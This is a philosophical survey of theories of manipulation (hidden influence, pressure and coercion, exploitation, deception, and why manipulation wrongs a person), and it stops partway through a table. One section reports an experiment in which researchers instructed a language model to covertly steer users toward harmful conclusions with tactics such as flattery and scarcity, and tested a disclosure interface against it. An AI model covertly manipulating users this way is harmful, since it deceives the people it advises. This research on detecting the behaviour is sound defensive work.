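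Susser and colleagues reason that people can allow for an influence once they know about it. The woman looking at the martinis could weigh her friends' efforts along with everything else, or resist them. She couldn't do either with the articles, because she took them for ordinary posts. They hold that autonomy requires both the competence to deliberate and the ability to endorse one's reasons as one's own. Hidden influence threatens the first because she deliberates without knowing that someone has arranged what she sees. It threatens the second because she can't endorse a plan she knows nothing about.

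On this view, hidden influence infringes her autonomy even if she would have stayed sober anyway. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might choose better.

The articles are a less clear case than they suggest. If the calorie counts were accurate, they gave her a real reason, and she may have stayed sober for the reason she thinks she did. Newspaper editors also select what people read, and their readers' decisions are still their own. The best reply is that newspaper readers know an editor chose the stories, while she did not know that anyone had chosen the articles for her.

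The other half of the argument is weaker. Susser and colleagues say that if someone knows another person is trying to tempt her or make her feel guilty, either she can't resist, which makes it coercion, or she can resist but doesn't, and bad reasons have moved her. The patient who stayed with his sighing doctor fits neither description well. He could have left, so the doctor didn't coerce him, but a sigh is hardly a reason offered for him to assess. Knowing about an influence also doesn't guarantee that a person can correct for it. A man may know that hunger makes him irritable and still snap at his children before dinner.

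### Hidden means and hidden intentions

The target of an influence may not see how it works, or she may not see what the influencer intends. Whitfield (2020), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, bases his definition on the second kind of ignorance. On his account, a manipulator tries to make someone want or do something other than what the manipulator believes to be her will, using methods that "obscure and render deniable" his intentions toward her. In one of his examples, a lobbying organization makes its mailings look like utility bills. The recipient can see the envelope, but not that a lobbyist is trying to get her attention.

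Iago hides both his means and his intentions. The nagging teenager hides neither, so nagging isn't manipulation on either reading. The guilt trip is harder to classify. If the patient realizes that the doctor is sighing to make him stay, he knows both her means and her intention. But she could still insist that she was only sad, which would be much less believable if she had begged him to stay. A guilt trip can therefore be manipulative on Whitfield's definition even when the target recognizes it, because the method leaves the intention deniable.

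The smoking warning shows why the kind of hiddenness matters. Sunstein objects that nobody can say exactly what has to be hidden. He asks whether a government that puts graphic pictures on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because ordinary smokers can tell roughly why the pictures are there and how they work. They add that smokers would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the pictures, hoping that smokers would turn to drinking instead. The pictures would frighten people in the same way and only the purpose would differ, so in this example the manipulation lies in the hidden intention.

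Another reason not to rely on hidden means to identify manipulation is that much harmless influence goes unnoticed. Guests may not notice the music that relaxes them. Planners sometimes plant roadside trees closer together near sharp bends, which makes drivers slow down by instinct. Susser and colleagues require the influence to be intentionally hidden, so they can exclude a planner who would happily explain the trees to anyone who asked. But their verdict then depends more on the planner's willingness to explain than on what drivers notice.

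### Klenk's objections

Klenk argues that hiddenness is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. It isn't sufficient because a patient on the operating table may be unaware of what a nurse is doing to him, though the nurse has no wish to hide it. Klenk makes this point briefly in a footnote, and a defender of the hidden-influence view can answer it by requiring that the manipulator intend to hide the influence.

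His cases against the claim that manipulation must be hidden are more troublesome. In one, which he takes from Gorin, an employee openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse so that she will lose a promotion to him. In another, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans for children, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly why they are appearing and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. In a third, Marianne believes that Twitter's algorithm favors posts that stir people up and knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her, but she still comes away more resentful.

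Defenders can say that bad reasons moved Zaire and Marianne, but that doesn't describe either woman very well, since neither accepts the advertisements or the posts as reasons. Explaining the algorithm to Marianne wouldn't help either, because she already understands it well enough. Klenk concludes that investigators should ask whether designers chose a feature because it reveals reasons to users, as his carelessness account requires, and worry less about whether it is hidden.

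Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on what the target notices rather than on what the manipulator does. A car salesman tells a customer to imagine what her colleagues would think if they saw her in a more expensive model. The account implies that he manipulates her only if she doesn't see through this appeal to her pride, although he does the same thing either way. Klenk worries that this would make people partly responsible for preventing their own manipulation, and would encourage governments to educate the public when they should be regulating the manipulators.

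This objection is less damaging, because an attempt to manipulate can fail. A salesman who fails to deceive a customer has still lied. Susser and colleagues similarly treat attempted covertness as central to manipulation, but reserve "succeeded in manipulating" for cases where the target stays unaware. They also recommend judging a practice by whether a reasonable person would expect it to result in manipulation. A regulator using this test could act against the salesman's methods without first finding a customer who fell for them.

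### What the influencer would have to disclose

Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea loosen Dowding's earlier, strict conditions for ideal persuasion. They hold that influence is free of manipulation if and only if it meets two conditions. Suitable Reasons requires that the influencer regard the reasons she offers as supporting the conclusion, though other considerations may outweigh them in her own case. For example, a teetotaler can recommend a local brewery's beer over a large manufacturer's if she thinks being local counts in its favor. Testimonial Honesty requires that she intend to give relevant and truthful information and that she not hide anything pertinent to her intentions.

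The candidate who quotes Scripture violates both conditions. He doesn't think Scripture supports his platform, and he hides his disbelief from voters who care about it. James violates Suitable Reasons. He may sincerely believe his arguments for atheism, but he doesn't think they give his cousin a reason to die. The doctor also violates it if she doesn't think her sadness is a good reason for her patient to stay, however obvious her sigh. This account improves on those that look only for something hidden. But a doctor who sincerely thinks her patient owes her his loyalty would pass, as would a teenager who honestly believes a new phone is essential.

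Some influence comes with no evident reason. The roadside trees are an example, as is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level without explaining why. Dowding and Oprea say that such influence fails Testimonial Honesty because it tells people nothing, so they count it as manipulative to some degree. They judge the degree by imagining that the influencer explains herself fully and truthfully. The more the explanation would embarrass her, the more manipulative the influence. They also ask whether the targets would consider themselves manipulated if they heard it. A cafeteria manager could easily admit to encouraging healthy eating. A supermarket manager might be less comfortable admitting that the products at eye level belong to the highest bidders.

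Suppose the teacher of an evening bookkeeping class phones every student in the third week to ask how things are going. She has noticed that students tend to drop out in the fourth week, and that those she has called usually don't. If she had to disclose her reason for calling, she could say, "I call everyone now because this is when people give up, and most of them are glad later that they didn't." Few students would mind, and the call would probably work just as well.

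Suppose a man sells prepaid funeral plans and phones widowers three weeks after their wives' funerals, saying he only wants to know how they are coping. If he disclosed his method, he would have to say, "I found you in the death notices, and I waited until the visitors had stopped coming." Few widowers would stay on the line after hearing that. His call works only if the widower believes he is calling out of kindness, while hers works whether or not the students know why she chose the third week.

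Both callers picked a moment when people are vulnerable, and neither mentioned it. The test separates them without condemning all unnoticed influence, but its weakness is that it relies on embarrassment. Dowding and Oprea cite the complaint that some governments will comfortably defend extremely manipulative policies, and a funeral salesman may be just as shameless. Asking the targets helps in his case, but it doesn't show whether disclosure would stop an influence from working. Dowding and Oprea accept that Marianne may know all about the algorithm, disagree with its purpose, and still be unable to override its effect.

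### An experiment with disclosure

Researchers can measure whether disclosure weakens an influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment in which 488 people in the United States asked a language model for advice. The researchers had instructed the model to steer each person toward a harmful conclusion without revealing that it had an agenda. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might push high-risk decisions. In each reply, the model could use one of 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority.

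Before the conversation, participants rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100. Each then chose a topic from those where their belief and confidence were lowest, and sent the model seven to ten messages. A control group of 250 people used an ordinary chat window. The other 238 used DISARM, an interface that interrupted after the third reply to warn them that the model could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM labeled each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be affecting them and the hidden incentive behind it.

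| Measure | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the model's goal (0–100 scale) | 15.30 points | 3.30 points |
| Average rise in confidence (0–100 scale) | 11.15 points | 10.73 points |
| Trust in the model's good intentions (1–7 scale) | 5.02 | 3.51 |

Disclosure reduced the average shift by 78 percent. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95 percent confidence interval, 7.9 to 16.3). People who saw the disclosures were also less willing to act on the advice, though their willingness fell less than their trust. They continued without any resistance in 40.5 percent of their messages and challenged the model's motives in only 4.6 percent.

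The study's design can't show whether the remaining 3.30 points came from manipulation that kept working after participants were warned. The model had already sent three replies before the first warning, so some of the shift may have happened while the influence was still hidden. Participants also chose from topics they had rated low, and low ratings tend to rise when people rate the same topic again. No group talked to an honest model, which would have shown how large that rise was. Disclosure may have removed nearly all of the influence or left a few points of it.

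The experiment also can't separate hidden means from hidden intentions, because DISARM revealed the model's tactics and its incentives together. Participants may have resisted because they recognized flattery, or because they learned that the adviser was working against them. Testing one version that revealed only the tactics and another that revealed only the incentives would help settle this. The result supports Susser and colleagues' claim that people can adjust for an influence they know about, at least on average and within a single conversation. It doesn't refute Klenk, whose argument requires only that some people are like Marianne.

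The disclosures also drew on more information than users of an ordinary chatbot have, since those users see only the text. Smith and colleagues had the model plan its tactic and incentive before writing each reply, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an automated classifier's labels hardly matched theirs.

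## Pressure, coercion, deception and exploitation

A teenager who nags for a phone hides nothing, so nagging does not count as manipulation on hidden-influence accounts. Several philosophers start from cases like this and treat manipulation, or at least some of it, as pressure that falls short of coercion.

### From a request to a threat

In their 1986 book on informed consent, Faden, Beauchamp and King compare ways a physician could get a patient to take a needed drug. The physician could convince the patient with reasons or use coercion. In a middle case, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physician makes it clear that a refusal would upset him or her. The patient is unconvinced but feels intimidated, and agrees in order to stay on good terms. Refusing would be "awkward and difficult", but not overwhelmingly hard. Faden, Beauchamp and King count such in-between cases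 as manipulation.

Joel Feinberg describes a "spectrum of force" that runs, from gentlest to strongest, through simple requests, enticement, persuasion, manipulation, coercive pressure, coercion proper, compulsive pressure and compulsion proper. He puts the line between forcing someone to act and merely getting them to act surprisingly low, "somewhere in the manipulation or persuasion part of the scale".

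Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) place manipulation between good-faith persuasion and coercion. It begins when an influencer stops trying to convince someone in good faith and instead puts calculated pressure on what he takes to be the "manipulable features" of her motives. It becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that no one could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

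A restaurant owner wants her cook to work on Sunday, his day off. Each time he says no, she goes one step further.

1. She asks him to come in.
2. She offers him double pay.
3. She explains that forty people have booked and that both of the other cooks are ill.
4. She says she had thought he was loyal, and stops speaking to him for the rest of the shift.
5. She tells him that anyone who lets her down will get the worst shifts until spring.
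6. She says she will fire him, which would cost him his work visa.

Applied to the cook, the three views give roughly these results.

| View | Where manipulation begins | Where coercion begins |
|---|---|---|
| Faden, Beauchamp and King | Step 4, and arguably step 2 | Step 6, if refusing is now overwhelmingly difficult |
| Feinberg | Step 4 | Step 5 is coercive pressure, and step 6 is coercion proper |
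| Kligman and Culver | Step 4, when she stops trying to convince him | Step 6, if no rational person would risk the visa |

Double pay in step 2, like the professor's extra credit, is neither persuasion nor coercion, so Blumenthal-Barby's objection to Faden, Beauchamp and King applies again. Step 4 is easier to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion stipulates that mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling are not coercion, and all three views agree that the owner's silence is not yet coercion proper. On Feinberg's scale, though, the owner may already be forcing the cook to act.

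The verdict on step 6 depends as much on the cook's circumstances as on the owner's threat. If the cook were a citizen with two other job offers, the same threat would be merely a nuisance.

### Pressure that doesn't fit the scale

Cohen rejects the idea that manipulation exerts more pressure than persuasion and less than coercion, partly because much manipulation involves no pressure. Someone who lists his preferred option first, knowing that order affects what people choose, isn't pressuring anyone.

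The other complaint is that manipulation can exert more pressure than coercion. Suppose a gang member tells a man to hand over his shoes or take a beating, while a rich man who likes to toy with people offers him a million dollars for them. The man might find the offer much harder to resist than the threat, yet people would normally call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative. Kligman and Culver's threshold has trouble here too. If "incentives" includes offers, a million dollars for a pair of shoes is a clear example of an incentive that no rational person would turn down.

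The obvious repair is to limit the scale to threats and other ways of making someone worse off, and leave out offers. This deals with the shoes, but not with another pair of cases from Cohen. Withdrawing encouragement from someone can put as much pressure on him as withdrawing welfare support, or more, yet people are still more likely to call the first manipulative and the second coercive. Since both make him worse off, the kind of loss seems to matter, and perhaps also who is entitled to impose it.

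The same words can be different kinds of influence in different contexts. "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" might be a reminder of the consequences of refusing, an attempt to pressure someone, or intimidation. Cohen thinks that only the relationship between the two people, including how seriously each takes the other, can determine which it is.

Even if the scale were accurate, its defenders would need to say where coercion starts. Some say it starts when a person can no longer resist, others when responsibility for the act shifts to the influencer. We have no reason to expect these points to coincide. At step 6, for example, the cook might still be able to refuse despite serious consequences, but most people would hold the owner responsible if the cook gave in.

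### Wood on coercion and exploitation

Allen Wood avoids measuring pressure. He defines coercion, exploitation and manipulation without making wrongness part of the definitions. According to Gerald Harrison's review of the collection containing Wood's essay, Wood thinks coercion occurs when a person either doesn't choose what she does or chooses it because she has no acceptable alternative. Manipulation is subtler and makes alternatives less attractive without removing them. On this view, the owner manipulates the cook at step 5 if the cook could live with the bad shifts, and coerces him at step 6.

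Wood looks only at what happens to the victim, so he can allow for coercion without a coercer and manipulation without a manipulator. A tree that falls on a woman restricts her movement as much as an attacker who pins her down. Marcia Baron replies that the natural word for this is "force". Harrison is inclined to agree. He points out that a person whose threats make someone cross the road may wrong her and injure her dignity, while a barking dog that has the same effect does neither. Liam Moore, who reviewed the same collection, reports that Wood understands freedom as independence from the will of others. If so, Wood himself has a reason to treat the attacker differently from the tree, which has no will.

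Wood's *Exploitation* (1995) defines exploiting a person as making use of that person's capacities by taking advantage of a vulnerability. This definition leaves open whether exploitation is wrong. A tennis player who keeps hitting to her opponent's weak backhand exploits it, and few people would object. Wood thinks people usually object to the exploitation of persons because they consider it shameful to exploit someone and degrading to be exploited. He applies the account to wage labor and surrogate motherhood.

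Coercion, manipulation and exploitation can each occur without the other two. A police officer who points a gun at a man and orders him to drop his knife coerces him, but she doesn't play on his feelings or make use of him. Cohen gives an example of manipulation on its own. Michael advises Rachel to take a master's degree until the job market improves. The advice is excellent, and he plans to do the same himself. But Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he gives the advice in a flat voice to keep her from guessing his plans. Cohen thinks Michael is manipulating her. But Michael makes no threat, so he isn't coercing her, and he has no ulterior motive, so he isn't exploiting her.

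Exploitation on its own might look like this. A man needs cash for his daughter's wedding on Saturday and wants to sell a painting. A collector who knows about the wedding offers him half of what it would fetch at auction next month, and tells him so. The man could borrow from his brother or invite fewer guests, but he takes the money. The collector has taken advantage of the man's hurry without misleading him, working on his feelings or leaving him with no acceptable alternative.

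Exploitation and coercion are harder to distinguish on Wood's definitions when someone's need is desperate. A driver stuck in a blizzard pays a tow truck operator ten times the usual fee because she would otherwise freeze. This is coercion by Wood's definition, although the operator has threatened nobody. Baron would presumably say that the snow forced her to pay and the operator exploited her, which seems a better description.

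The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that manipulation might lead people into exploitative contracts, and a small change to the painting case shows how. The collector starts telephoning three months before the wedding. He never promises to buy the painting, but he asks admiring questions about it in the hope that the owner will stop looking for other buyers, and the owner does. Two days before the wedding, the collector offers half price. Everything he says that day is true, and the owner reasons well when he accepts, because he can no longer get a better price in time. Someone who examined only the signing would see the exploitation but miss the manipulation that led to it.

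### The border with deception

Robert Goodin held in 1980 that all manipulation is deceptive. On Noggle's trickery account, every lie is manipulation. Cohen (2023) rejects both claims in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* and concludes that the two categories partly overlap.

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) includes a counterexample to Goodin, the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 United States presidential election. In it, a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and a voiceover insinuates that Barry Goldwater would probably start a nuclear war. People often treat the advertisement as a paradigm of political manipulation, but Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. The insinuation about Goldwater makes this less clear than he suggests. Cohen gives a clearer example of manipulation without deception,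 in which someone who isn't in a hurry asks to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make some copies". The statement is true and gives nobody a reason to step aside, but Cohen cites research in which it worked as well as a real excuse.

Cohen holds that a person can deceive someone without manipulating them. For example, a grumpy man who knows the way to the market tells a passerby "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. The man has deceived the passerby, but Cohen denies that this is manipulation, because the man has no plans for the passerby and gives no thought to how the passerby's mind works. Noggle would have to call it manipulation, though few people would do so unprompted.

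Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, distinguishes deception from manipulation by how a false belief is produced. Many philosophers define deception as intentionally causing a false belief, which Cohen thinks is too broad. A deceiver corrupts the "content" of the victim's judgment by giving it wrong information while leaving it working normally. A manipulator can cause a false belief by interfering with how the judgment works, which Cohen calls its "form".

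In Cohen's main example, a drug company makes its tranquilizers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe the blue pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. Pills have to be some color, and a color is neither true nor false, so Cohen says the company has manipulated its customers without deceiving them. He contrasts this with Kant's example of a man who packs a suitcase in plain view so that onlookers will think he is about to travel. The man says nothing, but by convention packing a suitcase means that someone is leaving, so he has communicated a falsehood.

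Accurate words can mislead in the same way as the blue pills. One shop posts a 3 percent surcharge for credit cards on its sign. The shop next door advertises the same difference as a discount for cash, expecting people to conclude wrongly that its prices are lower. Since both signs are accurate, Cohen classes the second as manipulation. He says the same of an advertiser who sets accurate information to a cheerful jingle, and of a doctor who gives a patient so many true details that the patient misunderstands them.

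Where deception begins depends on convention, which can change. If every manufacturer made its strong tranquilizers blue and its weak ones orange, customers could infer a pill's strength from its color, and a company that sold weak blue pills would be deceiving them.

Cohen adds that telling a falsehood isn't enough for deception either. The falsehood must directly cause the false belief, meaning that the listener takes it to justify the belief. He imagines a speaker who says something so implausible that the listener at first rejects it, but then decides that nobody would risk such an outrageous lie and believes it, as the speaker planned. Cohen calls this manipulation rather than deception because the listener relied on a misjudgment of the speaker's boldness. But people often believe one another partly because they think a lie would be too risky. If relying on that judgment rules out deception,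 many ordinary lies may not count as deception.

Krstić (2024) rejects the argument for this border between manipulation and deception. In the strongest version of the argument, compromising someone's reasoning is manipulative but not deceptive, while giving her misleading evidence that justifies a false belief is deceptive but not manipulative. Philosophers have used this argument to reject the traditional view that intentionally causing a false belief is enough for deception. Fallis's *Deceiving versus manipulating* (2024) also replies to Cohen and proposes a definition of deception based on evidence.

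Iago plants the handkerchief as misleading evidence and stirs up jealousy that makes Othello a worse judge of it. One plot can therefore use both methods, which is awkward for anyone who wants them to define separate kinds of act. Cohen's distinction is still useful for describing what an influencer did at each stage, even if it doesn't sort whole acts into deceptions and manipulations.

### The man on the water tower

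In Joel Rudinow's original story, which Noggle quotes at length, a man named Smith uses pressure as well as deception to try to get a bed in a psychiatric ward. After the admitting officer refuses him, Smith tells her that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that she will have to admit him. Half an hour later the police bring him back.

Smith deceives only the police. The officer who admits him knows his plan, but he has left her no other reasonable choice. Noggle calls what Smith does to the police psychological manipulation and compares it to a trick, which gets someone to choose one option while leaving the others open. He calls what Smith does to the officer situational manipulation and compares it to a trap, which closes options.

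Some situational manipulation doesn't change anyone's decision. For example, a party that redraws electoral districts in its own favor can win more seats with exactly the same votes. By contrast, legislators who attach a repellent amendment to a bill they oppose do change decisions, because they get the bill's supporters to vote against it. The political scientist William Riker described such tactics as "structuring the world so you can win". Noggle points out that redrawing districts seems no less manipulative when politicians do it openly, which is hard to explain with accounts based on deception or hidden influence. He suggests that it may be a different phenomenon with the same name, a power grab that exploits rules meant for other purposes.

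In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle had wanted to call what Smith does to the admitting officer "maneuvering" or perhaps "railroading". Baron, by contrast, counts changing a target's circumstances as a form of manipulation. On Wood's definition, Smith has coerced the officer if she has no acceptable alternative to admitting him.

Manipulation would be easier to define if we excluded cases where the manipulator changes the target's situation, but that would also exclude much of the pressure. When the restaurant owner threatens the cook with bad shifts, she changes his options. Even her silence at step 4 makes refusing more unpleasant. Anyone who counts the threat and the silence as manipulation can't also say that manipulators never change their targets' situations.

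### One definition for tricks and pressure

Rudinow first proposed that a manipulator tries to influence someone by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then dropped pressure because he thought it was manipulative only when the manipulator aimed it at a weakness that would leave the target unable to resist. His final version reads "deception or by playing upon a supposed weakness". The change is an improvement. The restaurant owner is manipulating the cook if she goes silent because she knows he can't bear anyone to be angry with him, but probably not if she goes silent because she is cross.

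The definition easily covers the police in Rudinow's story, but it covers the admitting officer only if being bound by the clinic's rules counts as a weakness. It also lists deception and playing on a weakness as alternatives without connecting them. Noggle tries to connect them through weak-willed choice.

Patricia Greenspan comes closer to requiring both coercion and deception than to accepting either one alone. In a 2003 paper, she says that manipulation seems to have "a foot in both" without fitting squarely in either. Her examples include how university administrators handle faculty, advertising, politics, and family life, where people more readily accept some manipulation, for instance to cheer up a friend. The restaurant owner fits her description if she exaggerates the number of bookings while she sulks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a definition that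 required both elements would exclude peer pressure without deception, as well as misdirection that involves no pressure. Greenspan's wording is cautious enough, however, to be read as a description of typical cases.

Baron looks for the common element in the manipulator's character. She describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how much a person tries to steer others, by what means and for what ends. The opposite vice is failing to step in when one should, like a host who lets a drunken guest drive home. Tricks and pressure can both be excessive, so Baron can explain why they are both forms of manipulation. But coercion can be excessive too, and so can offering good arguments to someone who has asked not to hear any more.

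Felicia Ackerman concluded in 1995 that no definition of manipulation would work, because the word has what she calls "combinatorial vagueness". The features associated with it include deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness and the inhibition of rational deliberation. None of these is enough on its own, and no single one has to be present. This account fits the variety of cases, but it doesn't explain why the list contains these features and not others.

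Cohen's 2025 book offers an explanation. He also treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with cases that resemble the paradigms to a greater or lesser degree, but he thinks that a metaphor holds the cluster together. To see an influence as manipulation is to see it as "mechanification", operating a person as if she were a mechanism. Kant used the same image when he complained of orators who "move men like machines". An influence fits the metaphor better the more it has of the following features:

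- an intention to influence the target in a mechanifying way
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting psychological vulnerabilities
- a lack of transparency
- effects the target doesn't want
- a departure from what people would expect in the situation

Iago's case has all six features. The nagging teenager is some way from the paradigm because the nagging is transparent and parents expect it, though it wears down a tired person's resistance. The smoking warning is even further from the paradigm.

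Two versions of a story about a party give some support to this approach. David tells Dina that useful people will be at the party, which is true and a good reason for her to go, but he is hoping that she will bring a friend of hers whom he likes. Cohen thinks this would not be manipulation if Dina had asked David whether she should go, but would be if David had approached her, knowing that she was interested in him. The reason David gives and his hidden motive are the same in both versions, so a definition based only on reasons and motives cannot distinguish them. A cluster account can also include who started the conversation and what Dina would have expected of David.

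However, the cluster account fits the cases well partly because its list includes much of what the rival accounts rely on, which leaves few cases that could count against it. The list also doesn't specify how much weight each feature has, so two people could agree about everything the restaurant owner did and still disagree about whether she manipulated the cook. Cohen accepts that there is no clear boundary.

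Anne Barnhill suggests a way to proceed without one. For many purposes in applied ethics, she argues, people can identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is objectionable. In the restaurant case, they could ask whether an employer may use a cook's dread of angering her to fill a shift.

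## Why manipulation wrongs a person

A restaurant owner who gets her cook to work a Sunday shift by using his fear of angering her may do him no lasting harm. He might even be glad of the money. Many people would still think he had grounds for complaint, and philosophers disagree about what those grounds are.

### Reasons used as levers

One common answer goes back to Kant's objection to moving people like machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two modern versions. Thomas Hill wrote in 1980 that Kant's duty to respect others includes trying to reason with them instead of manipulating them "by nonrational techniques". Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal ...".

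When the owner tells the cook she had thought he was loyal, she is using a word that she has found gets him to agree, much as she has found that kicking the freezer door opens it. She may never have asked herself whether loyalty requires a cook to give up his day off. This is why he can object to what she did even if the extra shift turns out well for him.

Kant seems to have had a very intellectual idea of rational agency, which is a problem for a Kantian answer. If respecting people means respecting only their capacity for argument, then any appeal to feeling is suspect. On that view, a woman would wrong her brother by telling him how frightened their father is in the hospital, hoping he will visit.

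Hill's phrase "nonrational techniques" suggests this reading, but Mills's image of reasons as levers doesn't. The father's fear is a good reason to visit, and the sister can appeal to her brother's feelings because they will help him see that. However, Mills's image also fits the heat pump salesman who uses sound arguments only because they sell, and his customers have little to complain about. Treating reasons as levers may therefore be a fault in the manipulator that doesn't wrong anyone. To explain the wrong, a Kantian also has to say what the manipulator does to the target.

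### Turning a person's agency against her

Massimo Renzo outlined such an explanation in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (2021) and drew out its Kantian side in *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length. The combined argument is roughly as follows.

1. When a person decides what to do, she is trying to do what she has reason to do, ideally for the right reasons.
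2. She has to go by her apparent reasons, meaning the reasons she seems to have in light of her beliefs, desires and emotions.
3. A manipulator intentionally makes her apparent reasons diverge from her actual ones.
4. She keeps deliberating, so her own effort to act well carries out his plan.
5. He is therefore using her capacity to act on reasons, which Kant considered central to humanity, as a means to his own ends.

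Renzo's example is Tom Sawyer, who pretends to enjoy painting his aunt's fence until his friends want to do it for him. His friends decide for themselves, and Tom's plan depends on that. Renzo thinks manipulation is so insidious because it relies on the victim's own decisions in this way, so the harder she tries to do what she has reason to do, the further she gets from doing it.

This account doesn't depend on the claim that manipulation bypasses reasoning. Renzo points out that getting a person drunk or hitting her on the head could disable her reasoning and stop her from acting on her reasons, but neither would be manipulation. The account also allows for appeals to feeling, since a fitting emotion brings a person's apparent reasons closer to her actual ones.

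Cody, the robber, used Valerie's agency for his own ends too. The difference must lie in the third step. Once Cody has threatened her, Valerie does have most reason to hand over the money, and she recognizes this. Renzo sets aside a similar case from war, in which soldiers use civilians as human shields and so give the enemy a new and genuine reason not to shoot. He also sets aside the brainwashing of child soldiers, which gives them new values, and he doubts that one analysis could cover all these cases.

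Some everyday pressure probably falls outside the account as well. If the cook correctly works out that working one Sunday is better than a winter of bad shifts, the owner hasn't distorted his view of his reasons, though he may still have a complaint that she threatened him unfairly. She would distort his view if she made him feel that taking a day off is a betrayal.

### Manipulation for the target's own good

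The phrase "his own ends" seems to exclude manipulators who mean well. In another version of the story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Renzo replies that such a manipulator is "still imposing [his] end" on the other person. The manipulator makes her happiness his end but doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

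Suppose Irving falsely tells Tonya that her former partner has already moved another woman in, and she stays away because she feels humiliated. Renzo's account counts this as manipulation, because Irving gets her to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Now suppose that Irving instead leaves the hospital's letter about her broken wrist on the kitchen table. She reads it, remembers why she left, and stays away for that reason. The letter brought her apparent reasons into line with her actual ones, so Irving has not turned her agency against itself. Defenders of a hidden-influence account might still object, since she may not know why the letter was there, but leaving it is surely the lesser wrong, if it is a wrong at all.

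The case is harder for people who think manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. Many medical ethicists assume this view when they say that manipulation invalidates consent. Tonya chose autonomously to leave, and Irving's lie protects that choice. Defenders of the view could say that the lie is not even pro tanto wrong, but then it wouldn't matter whether Irving could have helped her honestly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a better reply, that the lie undermines her autonomy temporarily but strengthens it overall. This would explain why the lie is both regrettable and justified, but only if it is permissible to reduce a person's autonomy now to increase it later.

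Renzo's reply has a limit too. Suppose Tonya told Irving on the night she left, "If I start to weaken, tell me anything you like." If he lies to her a month later, it is much less clear that he is imposing his end on her, because she chose both the end and the method. Yet he misuses her reasoning exactly as he would have without her permission. So whether he wrongs her seems to depend partly on what she agreed to.

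### Buss on choice and courtship

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Her first argument is that manipulators don't take away their targets' choices. They usually count on the targets to choose for themselves.

Three cases from Renzo illustrate her point. In each, Bianca has strong evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb, and she decides to kill him to save the people nearby. Clint is innocent. In the first case, Al, who dislikes Clint, has deliberately misled her. In the second, odd lighting has created an optical illusion. In the third, Al has given her a sincere but mistaken warning. Bianca reasons the same way each time, so if she acts autonomously when the lighting misleads her, it is hard to see why she doesn't when Al deliberately misleads her.

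Renzo concedes this but argues that Al wrongs Bianca when he deliberately misleads her, and therefore owes her something. If Clint can save himself by killing either Al or Bianca, he ought to kill Al, because Al has a duty to protect Bianca from the consequences of what he led her to do. In a milder case, someone who manipulates a woman into buying needlessly expensive insurance owes her the extra cost. Manipulators owe their victims only for what follows from the false belief. Othello would have had no right to kill Desdemona even if she had been unfaithful, so Iago's manipulation doesn't make it wrong to use force against Othello to save her.

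On this view, manipulation can wrong a person even when it leaves her autonomy intact, because the manipulator misuses that autonomy. Others reply to Buss by widening the idea of autonomy to include the ability to achieve one's chosen ends, which false beliefs make harder. But the odd lighting also makes Bianca's ends harder to achieve, and it doesn't wrong her. The wider idea can explain what she loses but not why she has a complaint against Al.

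Buss's second argument is that autonomous people would not rationally reject all manipulation, since it is "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is courtship. Couples tell stories at their weddings about, for example, a man who hid how keen he was for the first few weeks, or a woman who turned up at a concert she knew he was going to and pretended it was a coincidence.

An obvious reply is that manipulation people would agree to isn't the wrongful kind. In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler defend the link between the wrongness of wrongful seduction and autonomy. They ask why Buss doesn't simply say that deception makes such seduction wrong, and that deception is wrong because it violates autonomy. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* also appeals to autonomy, but makes the stronger claim that some seduction is always open to moral objection, even when it involves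 no force or fraud and doesn't exploit anyone's desperation.

Greenspan thinks autonomy is less central to close relationships, though it still sets limits on them. She suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship. This account fits courtship, where both people expect some strategic reserve but neither expects the other to be secretly married. It seems to identify wrongful manipulation better than any account that looks only at the target's reasoning. But it explains less about why manipulation is a distinctive wrong, since forgetting a birthday can also violate the terms of a relationship.

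### Absolute, pro tanto and presumptive wrongness

In the hidden bomb case, Irving interrogates Tonya, a captured terrorist. The case shows the difference between three views of how wrong manipulation is.

| View | Irving's manipulation of the terrorist | If an honest method would work as well |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation is absolutely wrong | Wrong, however many lives are at stake | He must not manipulate her |
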